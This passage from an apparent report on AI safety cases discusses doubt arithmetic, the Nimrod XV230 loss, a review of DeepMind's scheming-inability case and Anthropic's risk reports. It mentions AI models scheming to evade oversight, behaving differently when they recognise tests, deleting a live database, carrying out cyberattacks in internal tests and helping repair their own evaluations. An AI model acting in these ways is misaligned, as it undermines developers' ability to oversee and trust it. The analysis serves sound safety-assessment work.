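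While a defeater is open, the claim it challenges counts as "unsupported", and so does every claim that depends on that claim. A false claim also makes the claim above it unsupported rather than false. In Kleene's three-valued logic, by contrast, one false part makes an "and" statement false. Bloomfield and Rushby's rule suits arguments in general because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. In the agent case, a false criterion does make the verdict false, but only because each criterion is defined as necessary for safety.

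#### Accepting a residual doubt

Once the authors accept a defeater as a residual doubt, the logical assessment ignores it. Acceptance can therefore turn an unsupported conclusion into a supported one without any new evidence, so it needs a strict test. The authors must consider how likely they are to be wrong in treating the doubt as minor, and the worst that could happen if they are. The resulting risk has to be below a threshold for concern. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish four levels:

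| Level | Meaning | May it remain? |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | A single doubt exceeds the threshold. | No |
| Minor | A single doubt is below the threshold, but many together might exceed it. | Only if manageable |
| Manageable | A group of minor doubts stays below the threshold in number and combined severity. | Yes |
| Negligible | Even many doubts of this kind stay below the threshold. | Yes |

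Their example of a minor doubt is a static analyser's warning that a person has to judge because the analyser can't. Ten of these might be acceptable, but not 100. In an earlier report, *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) insist that accepting a doubt must be a conscious decision and that the safety case must record it.

A residual claim is therefore not automatically a residual doubt. The company can list criterion 8 as a claim it has not established, but it could not call the doubt about that claim negligible if the agent might delete a live database. This doubt is significant for a verdict of "safe unattended", so the company has to remove it or reduce the possible damage. Supervision reduces the possible damage, so the verdict can still be "safe under supervision".

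### The sum of doubts

Bloomfield and Rushby also describe a simple way to calculate confidence in a conclusion from the doubts about the claims it rests on. The doubt about a claim is the probability that it is false, as judged by the people assessing it. The doubt about the conclusion is at most the sum of the doubts about those claims.

Suppose the company has 5 percent doubt about criterion 7, 10 percent about criterion 8, 3 percent about criterion 9 and 2 percent about criterion 10, and treats the six checked criteria as certain. The doubts add up to 20 percent, so confidence in the conclusion is at least 80 percent.

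To see why, imagine 1,000 equally likely situations that fit everything the company knows. Criterion 7 fails in 50 of them, criterion 8 in 100, criterion 9 in 30 and criterion 10 in 20. If no two criteria fail in the same situation, 200 situations contain a failure. If some situations contain several failures, the sum counts them more than once, and the true number is below 200. Either way, all four criteria hold in at least 800 situations.

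The argument makes no assumption about whether the failures are independent. The same four doubts can give different results, but none below 80 percent:

| How the failures are related | Confidence that all four criteria hold |
|---|---|
| They never occur together. | 80% |
| They are independent. | 81.3% |
| They occur together as often as possible. | 90% |

The failures are unlikely to be independent here. If the company wrote artificial tasks, they may be both untypical of real work and easy to recognise as tests, so criteria 7 and 8 would tend to fail together. The company can sum the doubts without knowing how strong this link is. When the doubts are small, the resulting lower bound is only slightly below the figure that assumes independence, but the gap widens as the doubts grow. Four doubts of 25 percent give a lower bound of zero, compared with 32 percent if the failures are independent.

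The 80 percent bound depends on which doubts the company chose to count. If it also counted a 1 percent doubt about each of the six checked criteria, because of the conditions behind each pass, the bound would fall to 74 percent. Even 80 percent is low for a safety verdict. The most favourable figure in the table is well below the 99 percent a cautious company might require.

### The dispute over numerical confidence

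In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway published an influential criticism of methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments. According to Bloomfield and Rushby's summary, the criticism covered 12 methods. Five used Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how probabilities depend on one another, five used theories of evidence that represent ignorance separately from disbelief, and two used other approaches. Graydon and Holloway changed the examples that the methods' inventors had published, and showed that every method could give implausible results.

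Adding up doubts can also give an implausible result when the argument changes. If the company deletes criterion 8 from its safety case, the calculated confidence rises from 80 to 90 percent, although the agent is no safer and the argument is worse. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this problem, but answer that the shortened argument would no longer be deductive, so it should fail the logical assessment before anyone calculates a number. They suspect that the 12 methods went wrong because they combined assessing the logic with measuring confidence.

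This defence works only if somebody notices the missing claim. Bloomfield and Rushby's software can check the structure of an argument, but people have to judge whether each step follows. If the reviewers overlook the missing claim, the higher number will make the weaker argument look better.

In a note of August 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending their own formula for general use. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) explains that the calculated confidence falls with every level of the argument, so the figure for the conclusion is always very low. The formula also makes little distinction between claims that are all necessary for a step and claims that are different reasons to believe the same thing. Suppose testing and static analysis each leave a 10 percent doubt about whether a program has a certain fault. Adding the doubts would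 give 20 percent, but if either result is enough to rule the fault out, the combined doubt is at most 10 percent, and only 1 percent if the two methods err independently.

Their new method uses different formulas depending on how the claims support the conclusion, and they report that Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples do not affect it. They still consider the old formula appropriate for some steps. The old formula is valid for the top step of the agent case because all ten criteria are necessary, but it would be a poor choice for combining several experiments that all support criterion 8.

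The wider disagreement is about whether the numbers help at all, since some critics object that they give a false sense of precision. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that this can happen, and cite the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, where managers relied on risk calculations while engineers had serious concerns about seals in cold weather. But words can mislead too, as when decision-makers interpreted the phrase "fair chance" in different ways before the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. Bloomfield and Rushby's main tests are still logic and the search for defeaters. They now treat the numbers as an additional tool, used mostly to compare arguments and decide where more evidence is worth gathering.

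The four separate doubts are more informative than the total when used this way. Resolving criterion 8 would raise the lower bound from 80 to 90 percent, while resolving criterion 10 would raise it only to 82 percent. A reader who thinks 3 percent is far too little doubt about criterion 9 can replace that figure and recalculate.

### Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had ignited on a hot duct, most probably after overflowing during mid-air refuelling. The government asked the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate.

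The Nimrod had a safety case, which the manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had produced between 2001 and 2005. According to Haddon-Cave, in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of fire from the duct, was both open and unclassified. (The two groups therefore overlapped, and the percentages can't simply be added.)

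BAE Systems presented its work to the ministry's team and to QinetiQ, the independent adviser, at meetings in 2004. The company gave them the misleading impression that it had completed the task properly, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open or unclassified. For many of these hazards, its reports only vaguely recommended further work. The ministry's team did not read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ's staff approved the work without reading any of them. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalls that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session.

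The label on H73 was accurate at the time of the meetings, since nobody had properly assessed the hazard, but it had no effect on the decision. No rule prevented the ministry's team from approving a safety case with open hazards, and the people who approved it didn't know how many there were. They also had little motive to find out, because many of those involved assumed that an aircraft that had flown for 30 years was safe anyway.

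A rule against open hazards might not have saved the aircraft. The ministry's team later classified the remaining hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable", which Haddon-Cave says it plainly was not. That closed the entry without removing the danger. Assurance 2.0 tries to prevent this mistake by requiring authors to consider how likely they are to have misjudged a doubt and what would happen if they had. But a team already convinced the aircraft is safe could misjudge both the likelihood and the consequences.

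Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases", to focus attention on managing risk rather than assuming safety. He also endorsed advice from John McDermid and Tim Kelly of the University of York. They wanted authors to argue that "the risks are controlled", not that "the system is safe", and to identify where more work was needed. A new name could not have made BAE Systems disclose the open hazards. The York wording might have helped more, because anyone claiming that the risks were controlled would have had to explain how hazard H73 was controlled.

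A diagram can also hide open hazards. Kelly warned against a diagram that contains the claim "All identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and points to a separate hazard log for the details. If the Nimrod's reviewers had seen only such a diagram, they would have learned nothing about the open hazards.

### An outside review of DeepMind's safety case

In May 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) examined the argument using Assurance 2.0. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months and had little contact with DeepMind.

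DeepMind's argument has two branches. The first is that to cause severe harm by scheming, an AI must have both stealth equal to the most capable humans' and basic situational awareness, which includes knowing facts about its own deployment and using them. The second is that the model lacks at least one of these abilities, because it did poorly on tasks designed as proxies for them.

The reviewers first read the case independently so they would not influence one another. They then examined its scope, worked out how the model might cause harm, weighed the evidence and built arguments against the conclusion. Two of them checked the logic, each taking one branch and recording every defeater they found alongside the exact claim it challenged. They then criticised each other's work.

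#### Unresolved defeaters

The resulting list contains 20 defeaters, ten of which DeepMind had already named. For example, DeepMind had acknowledged that an AI may act too fast for human oversight and that its own tests may be too specific. The reviewers added others, such as the possibility that an AI with no situational awareness could find the information it needed in its instructions.

The reviewers also objected to the claim that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, which DeepMind used to argue that an AI would need exceptional stealth. They cited the faulty CrowdStrike software update of July 2024, which crashed 8.5 million computers without any stealth, and a trading error that cost Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012. The second example is weaker because the loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm.

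DeepMind wrote that the defeaters it named were important but that it expected the case to hold in the near future. The reviewers took this to mean that DeepMind had accepted the remaining risks, but DeepMind had not estimated them or explained why they were acceptable. The reviewers therefore concluded that nobody could assess them. They did not try to calculate confidence in the conclusion, because giving a number would have implied that the argument was otherwise sound.

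DeepMind published its own list of objections, which made it far more open than BAE Systems had been, and the reviewers praised it for this. But readers still couldn't tell from the list which objections would overturn the conclusion and which DeepMind had good reason to set aside.

#### What the tests supported

The reviewers judged each piece of evidence by how much more likely it would be if a claim were true than if it were false. The tests moderately supported the narrow claim that the model did not reliably show these abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the broader claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use.

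This is partly because a model can fail a task for many reasons, such as lacking situational awareness or just being bad at using the tools. The 11 situational awareness tasks were also not independent pieces of evidence, because nine of them required the model to realise that it could finish only by changing a configuration file. Most of the tasks also took place in a single session, whereas an AI with a memory could learn about its situation gradually.

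The reviewers' verdict also has limits. They judged the safety case by the standards for a deployment decision, but could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or had written it only as research. Robin Bloomfield, who helped create Assurance 2.0, co-wrote the review, and some of the faults the reviewers found were departures from that method's conventions. Their objections to the tests do not depend on those conventions.

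### Writing a residual claim that people can use

A residual claim should be specific enough to be proved false. BAE Systems left recommendations such as "Further work is required" beside many hazards, which give a reader nothing to test. The claim's scope also has to be exact. DeepMind claimed in its diagram that the model "could not" cause severe harm, but used the weaker "almost certainly incapable" in the paper's summary and discussed only harm through scheming in the text. The reviewers recommended narrowing the claim in the diagram or adding arguments for the other kinds of harm.

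Each claim also needs someone responsible for it. Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, describes an organisation so complex that it was hard to tell who was responsible for what. The military manual asks people who supply evidence for a safety case to understand that they are responsible for it and to report weaknesses. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, propose that the person who makes the final decision record what they do not understand about the system and whether it matters. They applied the idea to a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent, but have not yet tested whether such records reveal how well someone understands a decision.

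Order matters because readers can overlook a fatal hazard in a long list. Haddon-Cave found that military safety cases gave trivial hazards the same attention as catastrophic ones. The company could rank its residual claims by how much settling each one would raise confidence in the verdict. It should move a claim up the list if being wrong about it would cause unusually serious or permanent damage.

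Finally, the entry should state what would require a reassessment. In November 2004, a hot air duct ruptured in another Nimrod, XV227, which Haddon-Cave says should have been a "wake up call". If the entry for H73 had named a ruptured duct as a reason to reassess the hazard, someone would have had a clear duty to reassess it almost two years before the fire. DeepMind expected its safety case to apply to the model's immediate successors for four months, but did not tie this limit to anything measurable. The reviewers recommend tying it to conditions such as a model update, a jump in capability or a change in how people use the system.

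For the agent case, a list with these features might read as follows, with invented owners and the doubts from the earlier calculation:

| Residual claim | Doubt | Owner | Reopen if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8. In ordinary work, the agent runs destructive commands no more often than in tests. | 10% | Head of AI testing | The model or its instructions change, or the agent runs a destructive command in ordinary work. |
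| 7. The 300 tasks include every kind of work the agent will do, in similar proportions. | 5% | Chief engineer | A team gives the agent a new kind of work. |
| 9. The list of harms dated 1 December 2026 omits no serious harm. | 3% | Head of security | An incident at any company involves a harm that is not on the list. |
| 10. At any hour, staff stop the agent within five minutes of an alarm. | 2% | Operations manager | A drill or a real alarm takes longer, or staffing changes. |

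Specific wording can expose a weak claim before anyone tests it. Readers might accept a doubt of 2 percent for "Staff will act on alarms in time" without comment. The version in the table has a time limit, which they can compare with the nine seconds the PocketOS deletion took. Staff who always responded within five minutes would meet that claim and still be too late to prevent such a deletion, so the company would need an automatic stop or a much larger doubt.

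## How do AI developers state conclusions that tests cannot settle?

The company's own employees estimated the doubts attached to criteria 7 to 10. AI developers also rely on their employees' estimates when a model does too well on tests for the scores to settle a question. Anthropic did so in February 2026, when it had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace a junior researcher.

### The survey behind the Opus 4.6 verdict

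Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 describes the model's evaluations and the decision to release it. Under the company's policy, a model crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4 if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". Anthropic would then have had to identify the main risks from the model pursuing unintended goals and explain how it had reduced them to an acceptable level.

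No automated test covers a junior researcher's whole job, so Anthropic used shorter tasks. These included fixing hard software bugs, speeding up code for AI chips, forecasting time series, training a language model, training a controller for a four-legged robot and writing a compiler. Anthropic set cutoff scores in advance. If a model scored below them, Anthropic could easily rule out that it had crossed the threshold. Higher scores would not show that the model had crossed the threshold, because a model that can do each short task may still be unable to run a project for weeks.

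Opus 4.6 exceeded most of these scores, so the tests could no longer rule the threshold out and the criterion became unchecked. Anthropic relied mainly on its staff's impressions of the model's work on long, complex tasks, and on a survey of 16 employees. None believed that Opus 4.6 could fully automate an entry-level research or engineering job, even with the scaffolding (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) that they expected in the near future. But some felt that the model would already be close to the threshold with powerful enough scaffolding. One of the automated tests supports this view, because the model's performance more than doubled when an experimental scaffold replaced the standard one.

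A unanimous answer from 16 people is weaker evidence than it sounds. Even if Anthropic had picked them at random from a large workforce, the method that gave a bound of 0.99 percent for 300 clean runs would give 17 percent here, so up to about one employee in six might have answered yes. Asking 1,000 employees would measure their opinion more precisely, but it would not show whether that opinion was right.

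The specialist teams summarised their findings in a report, another internal team reviewed it, and the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy made the decision. Anthropic stated its determination that Opus 4.6 "does not cross" the threshold. It immediately repeated a warning from its previous model's card that "confidently ruling out these thresholds is becoming increasingly difficult", and on the next page mentioned uncertainty about whether the model had reached this threshold. The three statements are compatible, but quoting only the determination makes it sound like a test result. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the survey did not adequately support a related conclusion in the company's February risk report.

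Anthropic made the verdict less important by preparing the sabotage risk report that crossing the threshold would have required. In it, Anthropic rated the risk "very low but not negligible".

#### The card's other verdicts

The same card contains conclusions about weapons and hacking, for which the mix of evidence was different.

| Subject | Test results | Judgment | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
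| AI research | Above most of the rule-out scores | Staff survey and impressions | Threshold not crossed, but increasingly hard to rule out |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Better than earlier models on a set of biology tasks | Experts found critical errors in plans that people made with the model's help. | Threshold not crossed, but less clearly than Anthropic would like |
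| Hacking | About 100 percent on one benchmark with 30 attempts per task, and 66 percent on another with one attempt | Staff saw abilities that the benchmarks do not capture. | None, because the policy set no formal threshold |

Anthropic attributes its doubt about the weapons verdict to its limited understanding of who might attack, which abilities they lack and how a model's help would change the danger. Its understanding is limited partly because some information is restricted. This explanation is more useful to a reader than a general statement that the verdict is uncertain, because it indicates that much of the doubt would remain after further testing of the model.

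The word "saturated" needs a definition. Anthropic applies it to all its hacking tests, including the benchmark on which the model solved 66 percent of tasks at the first attempt. A third of the tasks were unsolved, so a better model could apparently still score higher on that benchmark.

Anthropic also discloses that its staff, under time pressure, used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug its own evaluation software and analyse the results. Anthropic does not believe this was a significant risk, partly because it found no evidence that the model had dangerous goals. That argument is somewhat circular, since some of the evidence may have come from evaluations that the model helped to repair. Because of the disclosure, however, outsiders can still examine the remaining claim that the model's repairs did not distort its own scores.

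### The August 2026 risk report

By August, Anthropic was setting out its reasoning more explicitly. Its *Risk Report* (2026) considers three dangers: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment section addresses whether a model with access to an organisation's systems might tamper with them in a way that leads to catastrophe. The argument has eight numbered claims, compared with four in Anthropic's February report.

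| Claim | Likelihood or rating | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight on purpose. | Unlikely | Observed performance, and a judgment that it reflects what the models can do |
| 2. Known misalignment will cause harm. | Low | Observed misbehaviour, and a judgment of how serious it is |
| 3. The models have severe misalignment that nobody has noticed and that affects most of their behaviour. | Very unlikely | Tests and experience with earlier models, combined by judgment |
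| 4. Unnoticed severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts will cause harm. | Low | Similar to claim 3, but weaker because such behaviour is rarer |
| 5. Safeguards will prevent catastrophe from the misalignment in claims 2 and 4. | Likely | Evaluations of the safeguards, and judgment |
| 6. Safeguards will prevent catastrophe from the misalignment in claim 3. | Somewhat likely | Judgment |
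| 7. The list of ways in which harm could occur is good enough. | Sufficient | Judgment |
| 8. Somebody will deliberately make a model misaligned and cause harm. | Low | Judgment of the difficulty and of people's motives |

None of the eight rests on machine-scored evidence alone. Claim 7 is close to criterion 9 of the agent case. Anthropic considered eight routes to catastrophe and accepts the list mainly because careful people could not think of others.

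#### From the claims to a rating

The total risk is a sum of three parts: harm through the eight listed routes, harm through routes nobody listed (claim 7) and harm from deliberate tampering (claim 8). Anthropic divides the first part by type of misalignment. For each type, the risk is roughly

(chance that it is present) × (harm it would do if nothing stopped it) × (chance that safeguards fail).

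Anthropic has observed the known misalignment, so the chance that it is present is high, and the product is small only because Anthropic rates the other two factors as low. Unnoticed misalignment that affects most behaviour could do very great harm, and the safeguards are only somewhat likely to work, so the conclusion there depends almost entirely on claim 3.

Anthropic supports claim 3 with four sub-claims. It considers such misalignment "unlikely" given its experience with earlier models, "somewhat unlikely" given experiments in which it made models misaligned on purpose, "somewhat unlikely" given how it trained the current models, and "unlikely" given its tests of them. Anthropic combines these into an overall judgment of "very unlikely".

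Whether that step is justified depends on how independent the four lines of evidence are. Suppose "unlikely" means 15 percent and "somewhat unlikely" means 30 percent, and that each line of evidence alone would bring someone from even odds to that figure. (These numbers are invented.) If the four are independent, their odds multiply:

(0.15/0.85)² × (0.30/0.70)² ≈ 0.0057

That is a probability of about 0.6 percent, which most people would call very unlikely. But Anthropic's inference from earlier models assumes that severe misalignment would have been noticed, and therefore that claim 1 is true. Suppose claim 1 has a 10 percent chance of being false, and that all four lines of evidence are worthless if it is. The probability becomes 0.9 × 0.0057 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 5.5 percent. Nearly all of that comes from doubt about claim 1, so more evidence of the same four kinds would hardly reduce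 it.

When probabilities are given in words such as "likely", readers can also miss how quickly doubt grows over several steps. Part of claim 5 has four steps: a model that tried to cause harm would try repeatedly, many of the attempts would be in places that Anthropic monitors, Anthropic would notice at least one, and it would then prevent the harm. If "likely" means 80 percent at each step, given that the earlier steps hold, the chance that all four hold is only about 41 percent.

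#### Limitations and the final adjustment

The limitations section has four entries, and each threatens particular claims:

| Limitation | Claims it would weaken |
|---|---|
| Covert capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes. | Claim 1, and every claim that treats a lack of observed misbehaviour as reassuring |
| Abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow. | Claim 3, where it relies on earlier models |
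| Models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. | Claim 3, where it relies on tests |
| Misalignment limited to certain contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects. | Claims 4 and 5 |

These entries are much more specific than the phrase "further work is required" in the Nimrod reports. The third entry is the same doubt as criterion 8. None of the four headings concerns claim 7, although the rest of the argument would not cover a route to catastrophe that was left off the list.

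Anthropic sets the final rating by judgment rather than calculating it from the claims. It raised the rating from "very low" in February to "low" in August. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but chose "low" because it was less certain. Anthropic gives the same reason in the release document for a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, where it refers to recently disclosed incidents in hacking evaluations. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes these incidents as cyberattacks that three of Anthropic's models carried out during internal tests. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), also guessed that the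 risk was low, though mainly for a different reason.

Reporting a risk as "low" instead of "very low" is a sensible way to allow for doubts that the argument leaves out. But "low" can then mean either a higher estimate of the risk or the same estimate held with less confidence. A higher estimate is a reason to add safeguards, whereas lower confidence may first be a reason to investigate. A developer could report both the estimate and its confidence by writing, "Our arguments support 'very low', but we report 'low' because recent incidents make us trust them less."

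Developers also rate models by comparing them with earlier ones. Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Claude Opus 5 as "very low" largely because Opus 5 showed no new worrying properties and was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which already had that rating. This saves work, but any mistake in the Fable 5 assessment carries over to the Opus 5 rating. A rating made this way should therefore lapse when the developer revises the earlier one.

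#### A new threshold for AI research

Anthropic also replaced its threshold for automated AI research between the two reports. SiliconANGLE quotes the new threshold as "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". Anthropic judged that its models had not caused such a doubling, but said it was less confident than before.

Whether a model has doubled the company's pace of progress depends on somebody's estimate, because nobody can observe how fast the company would have progressed without AI. This is true even though a doubling is an exact threshold and sounds easier to measure than the ability to replace a junior researcher. Suppose the company's results improve by 30 points in a year, and its staff think they would have improved by 20 without AI. By that estimate, the pace has risen by half. If the true figure without AI is 14, the pace has more than doubled.

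#### A claim that a program could have checked

Some claims rest on judgment only because nobody has written an automated check. The Next Web reports that, from May 2025 until April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on about 133 million conversations with contractors. A program can test every hour whether a filter is switched on, though whether the filter would stop a determined expert is partly a matter of judgment.

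A developer preparing a safety report could check whether a machine could settle any part of each claim that rests on judgment. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi credits Anthropic with revealing problems it did not have to disclose, presuming that it has not left out the worst ones. Outsiders cannot check that presumption from Anthropic's report alone.

### Thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

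OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day as Opus 4.6. OpenAI's policy defines "High" capability in AI self-improvement as having about the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI concluded that the model had not reached this level. Readers could see which criterion OpenAI applied, and that its High rating for cybersecurity was a precaution. But OpenAI stated its conclusion as a label, without a range, so readers could not tell whether the model had narrowly missed the threshold or was far below it.

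Google DeepMind's policy partly solves this problem. For each dangerous ability, it defines a critical level and a lower "alert threshold" that a model is expected to reach before it becomes dangerous. In November 2025, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but not the critical level. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 was in a similar position on AI research. It exceeded most of the warning scores, but people judged that it had not crossed the threshold itself. Google has a standard term for this situation, while Anthropic had to explain it in the text around its verdict.

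The alert threshold is a machine-checked criterion if a program scores the tests, and the critical level usually is not. A report that prints both results in one table should mark the difference, or readers may assume that the same kind of test produced both. (OpenAI and Google have both released stronger models since.)

### STREAM, a standard for reporting evaluations

Readers can weigh a developer's judgment only if they know what the tests involved. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a list of what developers should disclose about tests of models' chemical and biological abilities. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies, and limited the first version to benchmarks. They say developers often omit basic details. For example, OpenAI changed a published biology test from multiple-choice to open-ended questions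 for its model o3. This probably made the test more realistic, but outsiders cannot interpret the score unless OpenAI documents the change.

The standard has 28 criteria in six groups:

| Group | Examples of what a report should include |
|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | The danger concerned, and which results would rule the ability in or out |
| Construction and grading | The number of questions, how graders scored them, and how well graders agreed |
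| Eliciting the model's ability | The exact version tested, and which safeguards were active |
| Model performance | Average and best scores, a measure of uncertainty, and the number of runs |
| Comparison with people | Who the people were and how they did, or why no comparison was possible |
| Interpretation | The overall conclusion, what would prove it false, and any notable disagreement about it |

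The interpretation criteria also cover predictions of how well models will soon perform, and how much time staff had to study the results before release. Developers can meet these criteria once for a whole set of evaluations. If a detail could help an attacker, McCaslin and colleagues recommend leaving it out of the public report, giving it to an independent body and publishing a statement from that body.

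Outsiders can grade a report on each of the same criteria. The highest possible score varies because some criteria are alternatives. By a count of the list, 23 criteria apply to a human-graded benchmark with a human comparison, but only 19 apply to an automatically graded multiple-choice test without one. A score of 18 could therefore be nearly perfect or fairly poor, so a published score should state how many criteria applied.

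McCaslin and colleagues state that the standard covers only the quality of the reporting. A developer could meet every criterion by fully describing a badly designed test, so a high score would not mean that the test was good or that the model is safe.

The standard does not cover staff surveys, but its criteria on interpretation suit them well. To meet the criterion of giving the conditions under which its conclusion would be false, Anthropic would have had to state beforehand how many of the 16 employees needed to say yes for it to treat the threshold as crossed. To meet the criterion of reporting disagreement, it would have had to give the number who thought the model was already close to the threshold, instead of only "some", as in the card's summary.

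### What the EU code requires

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most capable models that sign its safety chapter must give the EU's AI Office a report on each such model. Several of the required contents concern uncertainty:

- The developer must explain its uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into other systems.
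- It must justify why the risks are acceptable and describe the safety margin it has left. The margin has to allow for uncertainty about the sources of risk, the tests and the safeguards.
- It must describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.
- It must include the results of the relevant evaluations, with at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each.

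The code lets developers estimate risks in words, so they may give an overall verdict like "low" without a confidence interval or numerical probability, as long as they justify it. They must also describe when the justification would fail, which is probably more useful than a number would be. For Opus 4.6, one such condition would be a new scaffold that greatly improved the model's performance on long tasks.

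The public may see much less than the AI Office does, because signatories have to publish only a summary, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

### Should judgment decide the verdict?

The main argument for relying on expert judgment is that the alternatives are worse. Once a model exceeds the scores that were supposed to rule out an ability, a developer that accepts only test results must leave the question open or treat the ability as present. New tests take time to build, and the next model may exceed their cutoffs too. Anthropic expects to rely more on expert judgment for AI research. It says it already does so for other risks, when experts attack a model or test how much it helps people.

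Experts can also notice things that scores don't capture. In METR's study, maintainers rejected AI-written code that had passed its tests. Similarly, Anthropic's employees had used Opus 4.6 in their own research and had seen where it lost track of a long project or needed help from a colleague. Short tests are poor measures of the abilities the company thought the model lacked, such as working with others to solve problems over a long period.

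But experts can be wrong about their own work. In a METR trial published in July 2025, 16 experienced programmers completed tasks in projects they knew well, with AI tools allowed for a random half of the tasks. Afterwards they estimated that the tools had made them 20 percent faster, but they had been 19 percent slower. The tools have improved a great deal since, and judging one's own speed differs from judging whether a model could replace a colleague. Still, the trial shows that people who are familiar with a tool can misjudge what it can do.

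Employees may also be biased, either because they want their employer to release the model or because they are so impressed by it that they overrate it. Nobody outside the company can reproduce their judgment, and Anthropic made it the main evidence only after the test results stopped being reassuring. That order is reasonable if the tests were only meant to rule an ability out. Their judgment would be more convincing if the developer had specified whom to ask, what to ask and which answer would be decisive before it saw the scores.

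Developers could word a verdict so that its basis is clear. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic might have written: "We judge that the model has not crossed the threshold. Automated tests no longer rule this out. None of 16 employees thought the model could fully automate the job, though some thought it would be close with better scaffolding." This is barely longer than the original determination, and someone who quoted only the first sentence would still present the conclusion as a judgment.

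Developers can also ask for predictions they can check later. The company in the agent case could ask 16 engineers to predict, separately and in writing, how many destructive commands reviewers will stop in the agent's next 1,000 supervised tasks. If most predict none and the reviewers stop four, the engineers trust the agent too much, and the company should give less weight to their opinion on criterion 8.

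## What can outside auditors conclude when evidence is missing or withheld?

The engineers making those predictions would work for the company, so a customer might prefer an outside auditor's opinion. But evidence may be missing, which leaves the auditor unable to reach a conclusion, or the auditor may see the evidence but have to withhold it from readers, who then can't check the conclusion. Financial auditors have long had rules for missing evidence, while AI auditors have only begun to deal with either problem.

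### Four audit opinions

A financial auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts contain a material misstatement, meaning one that could influence the decisions of people who use the accounts. A misstatement is pervasive if its effects spread through the accounts, if it affects a substantial part of them, or if readers can't understand the accounts without knowing about it. Under International Standard on Auditing 705, the choice of opinion depends on whether the auditor has found a misstatement or lacks evidence, and on how much that matters:

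| | Not material | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evidence shows a misstatement | Unmodified | Qualified | Adverse |
| The auditor cannot get enough evidence | Unmodified | Qualified | Disclaimer |

Auditors give an unmodified opinion when they conclude that the accounts are fair in all material respects, and a qualified opinion when they conclude that the accounts are fair except for a named matter. They give an adverse opinion when they conclude that the accounts are not fair. In a disclaimer, they give no opinion.

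Suppose a company makes a profit of £10 million and its auditor treats anything above £500,000 as material. If nobody counted the goods in a warehouse that should hold £50,000 of stock, the opinion can still be unmodified. If the warehouse should hold £2 million, the auditor would qualify the opinion, saying the accounts are fair except for the possible effects of that stock. If a fire destroyed all the sales records, the auditor would have to disclaim an opinion. If the records survived and showed that half the sales never happened, the opinion would be adverse.

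The auditor needs to know how much an error in the stock figure would matter, but not whether there is one. Similarly, the company in the agent case has to ask how much failing an unchecked criterion would matter when it decides whether that criterion should cap the verdict.

Qualified opinions are harder to use for safety than for financial accounts. When the stock figure is uncertain, a reader can still rely on the figures for cash and debts. But "the agent is safe to work unattended, except that it may behave differently outside tests" is useless, because the exception could make the rest of the sentence false. The lack of evidence about criterion 8 is pervasive for the grade "safe unattended", so the auditor should disclaim an opinion on it. The same auditor could give an unmodified opinion on "safe under supervision" if the approval step works, since that grade can hold even if criterion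 8 fails.

Sometimes a company restricts what the auditor may see. If the restriction is likely to lead to a qualified opinion or a disclaimer, the auditor must ask management to lift it, and must tell the board if management refuses. If the possible effects are material and pervasive, the auditor must resign if practicable, or otherwise issue a disclaimer. A company that hides important records therefore loses its clean opinion, which gives it a reason to hand them over.

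### Reasonable and limited assurance

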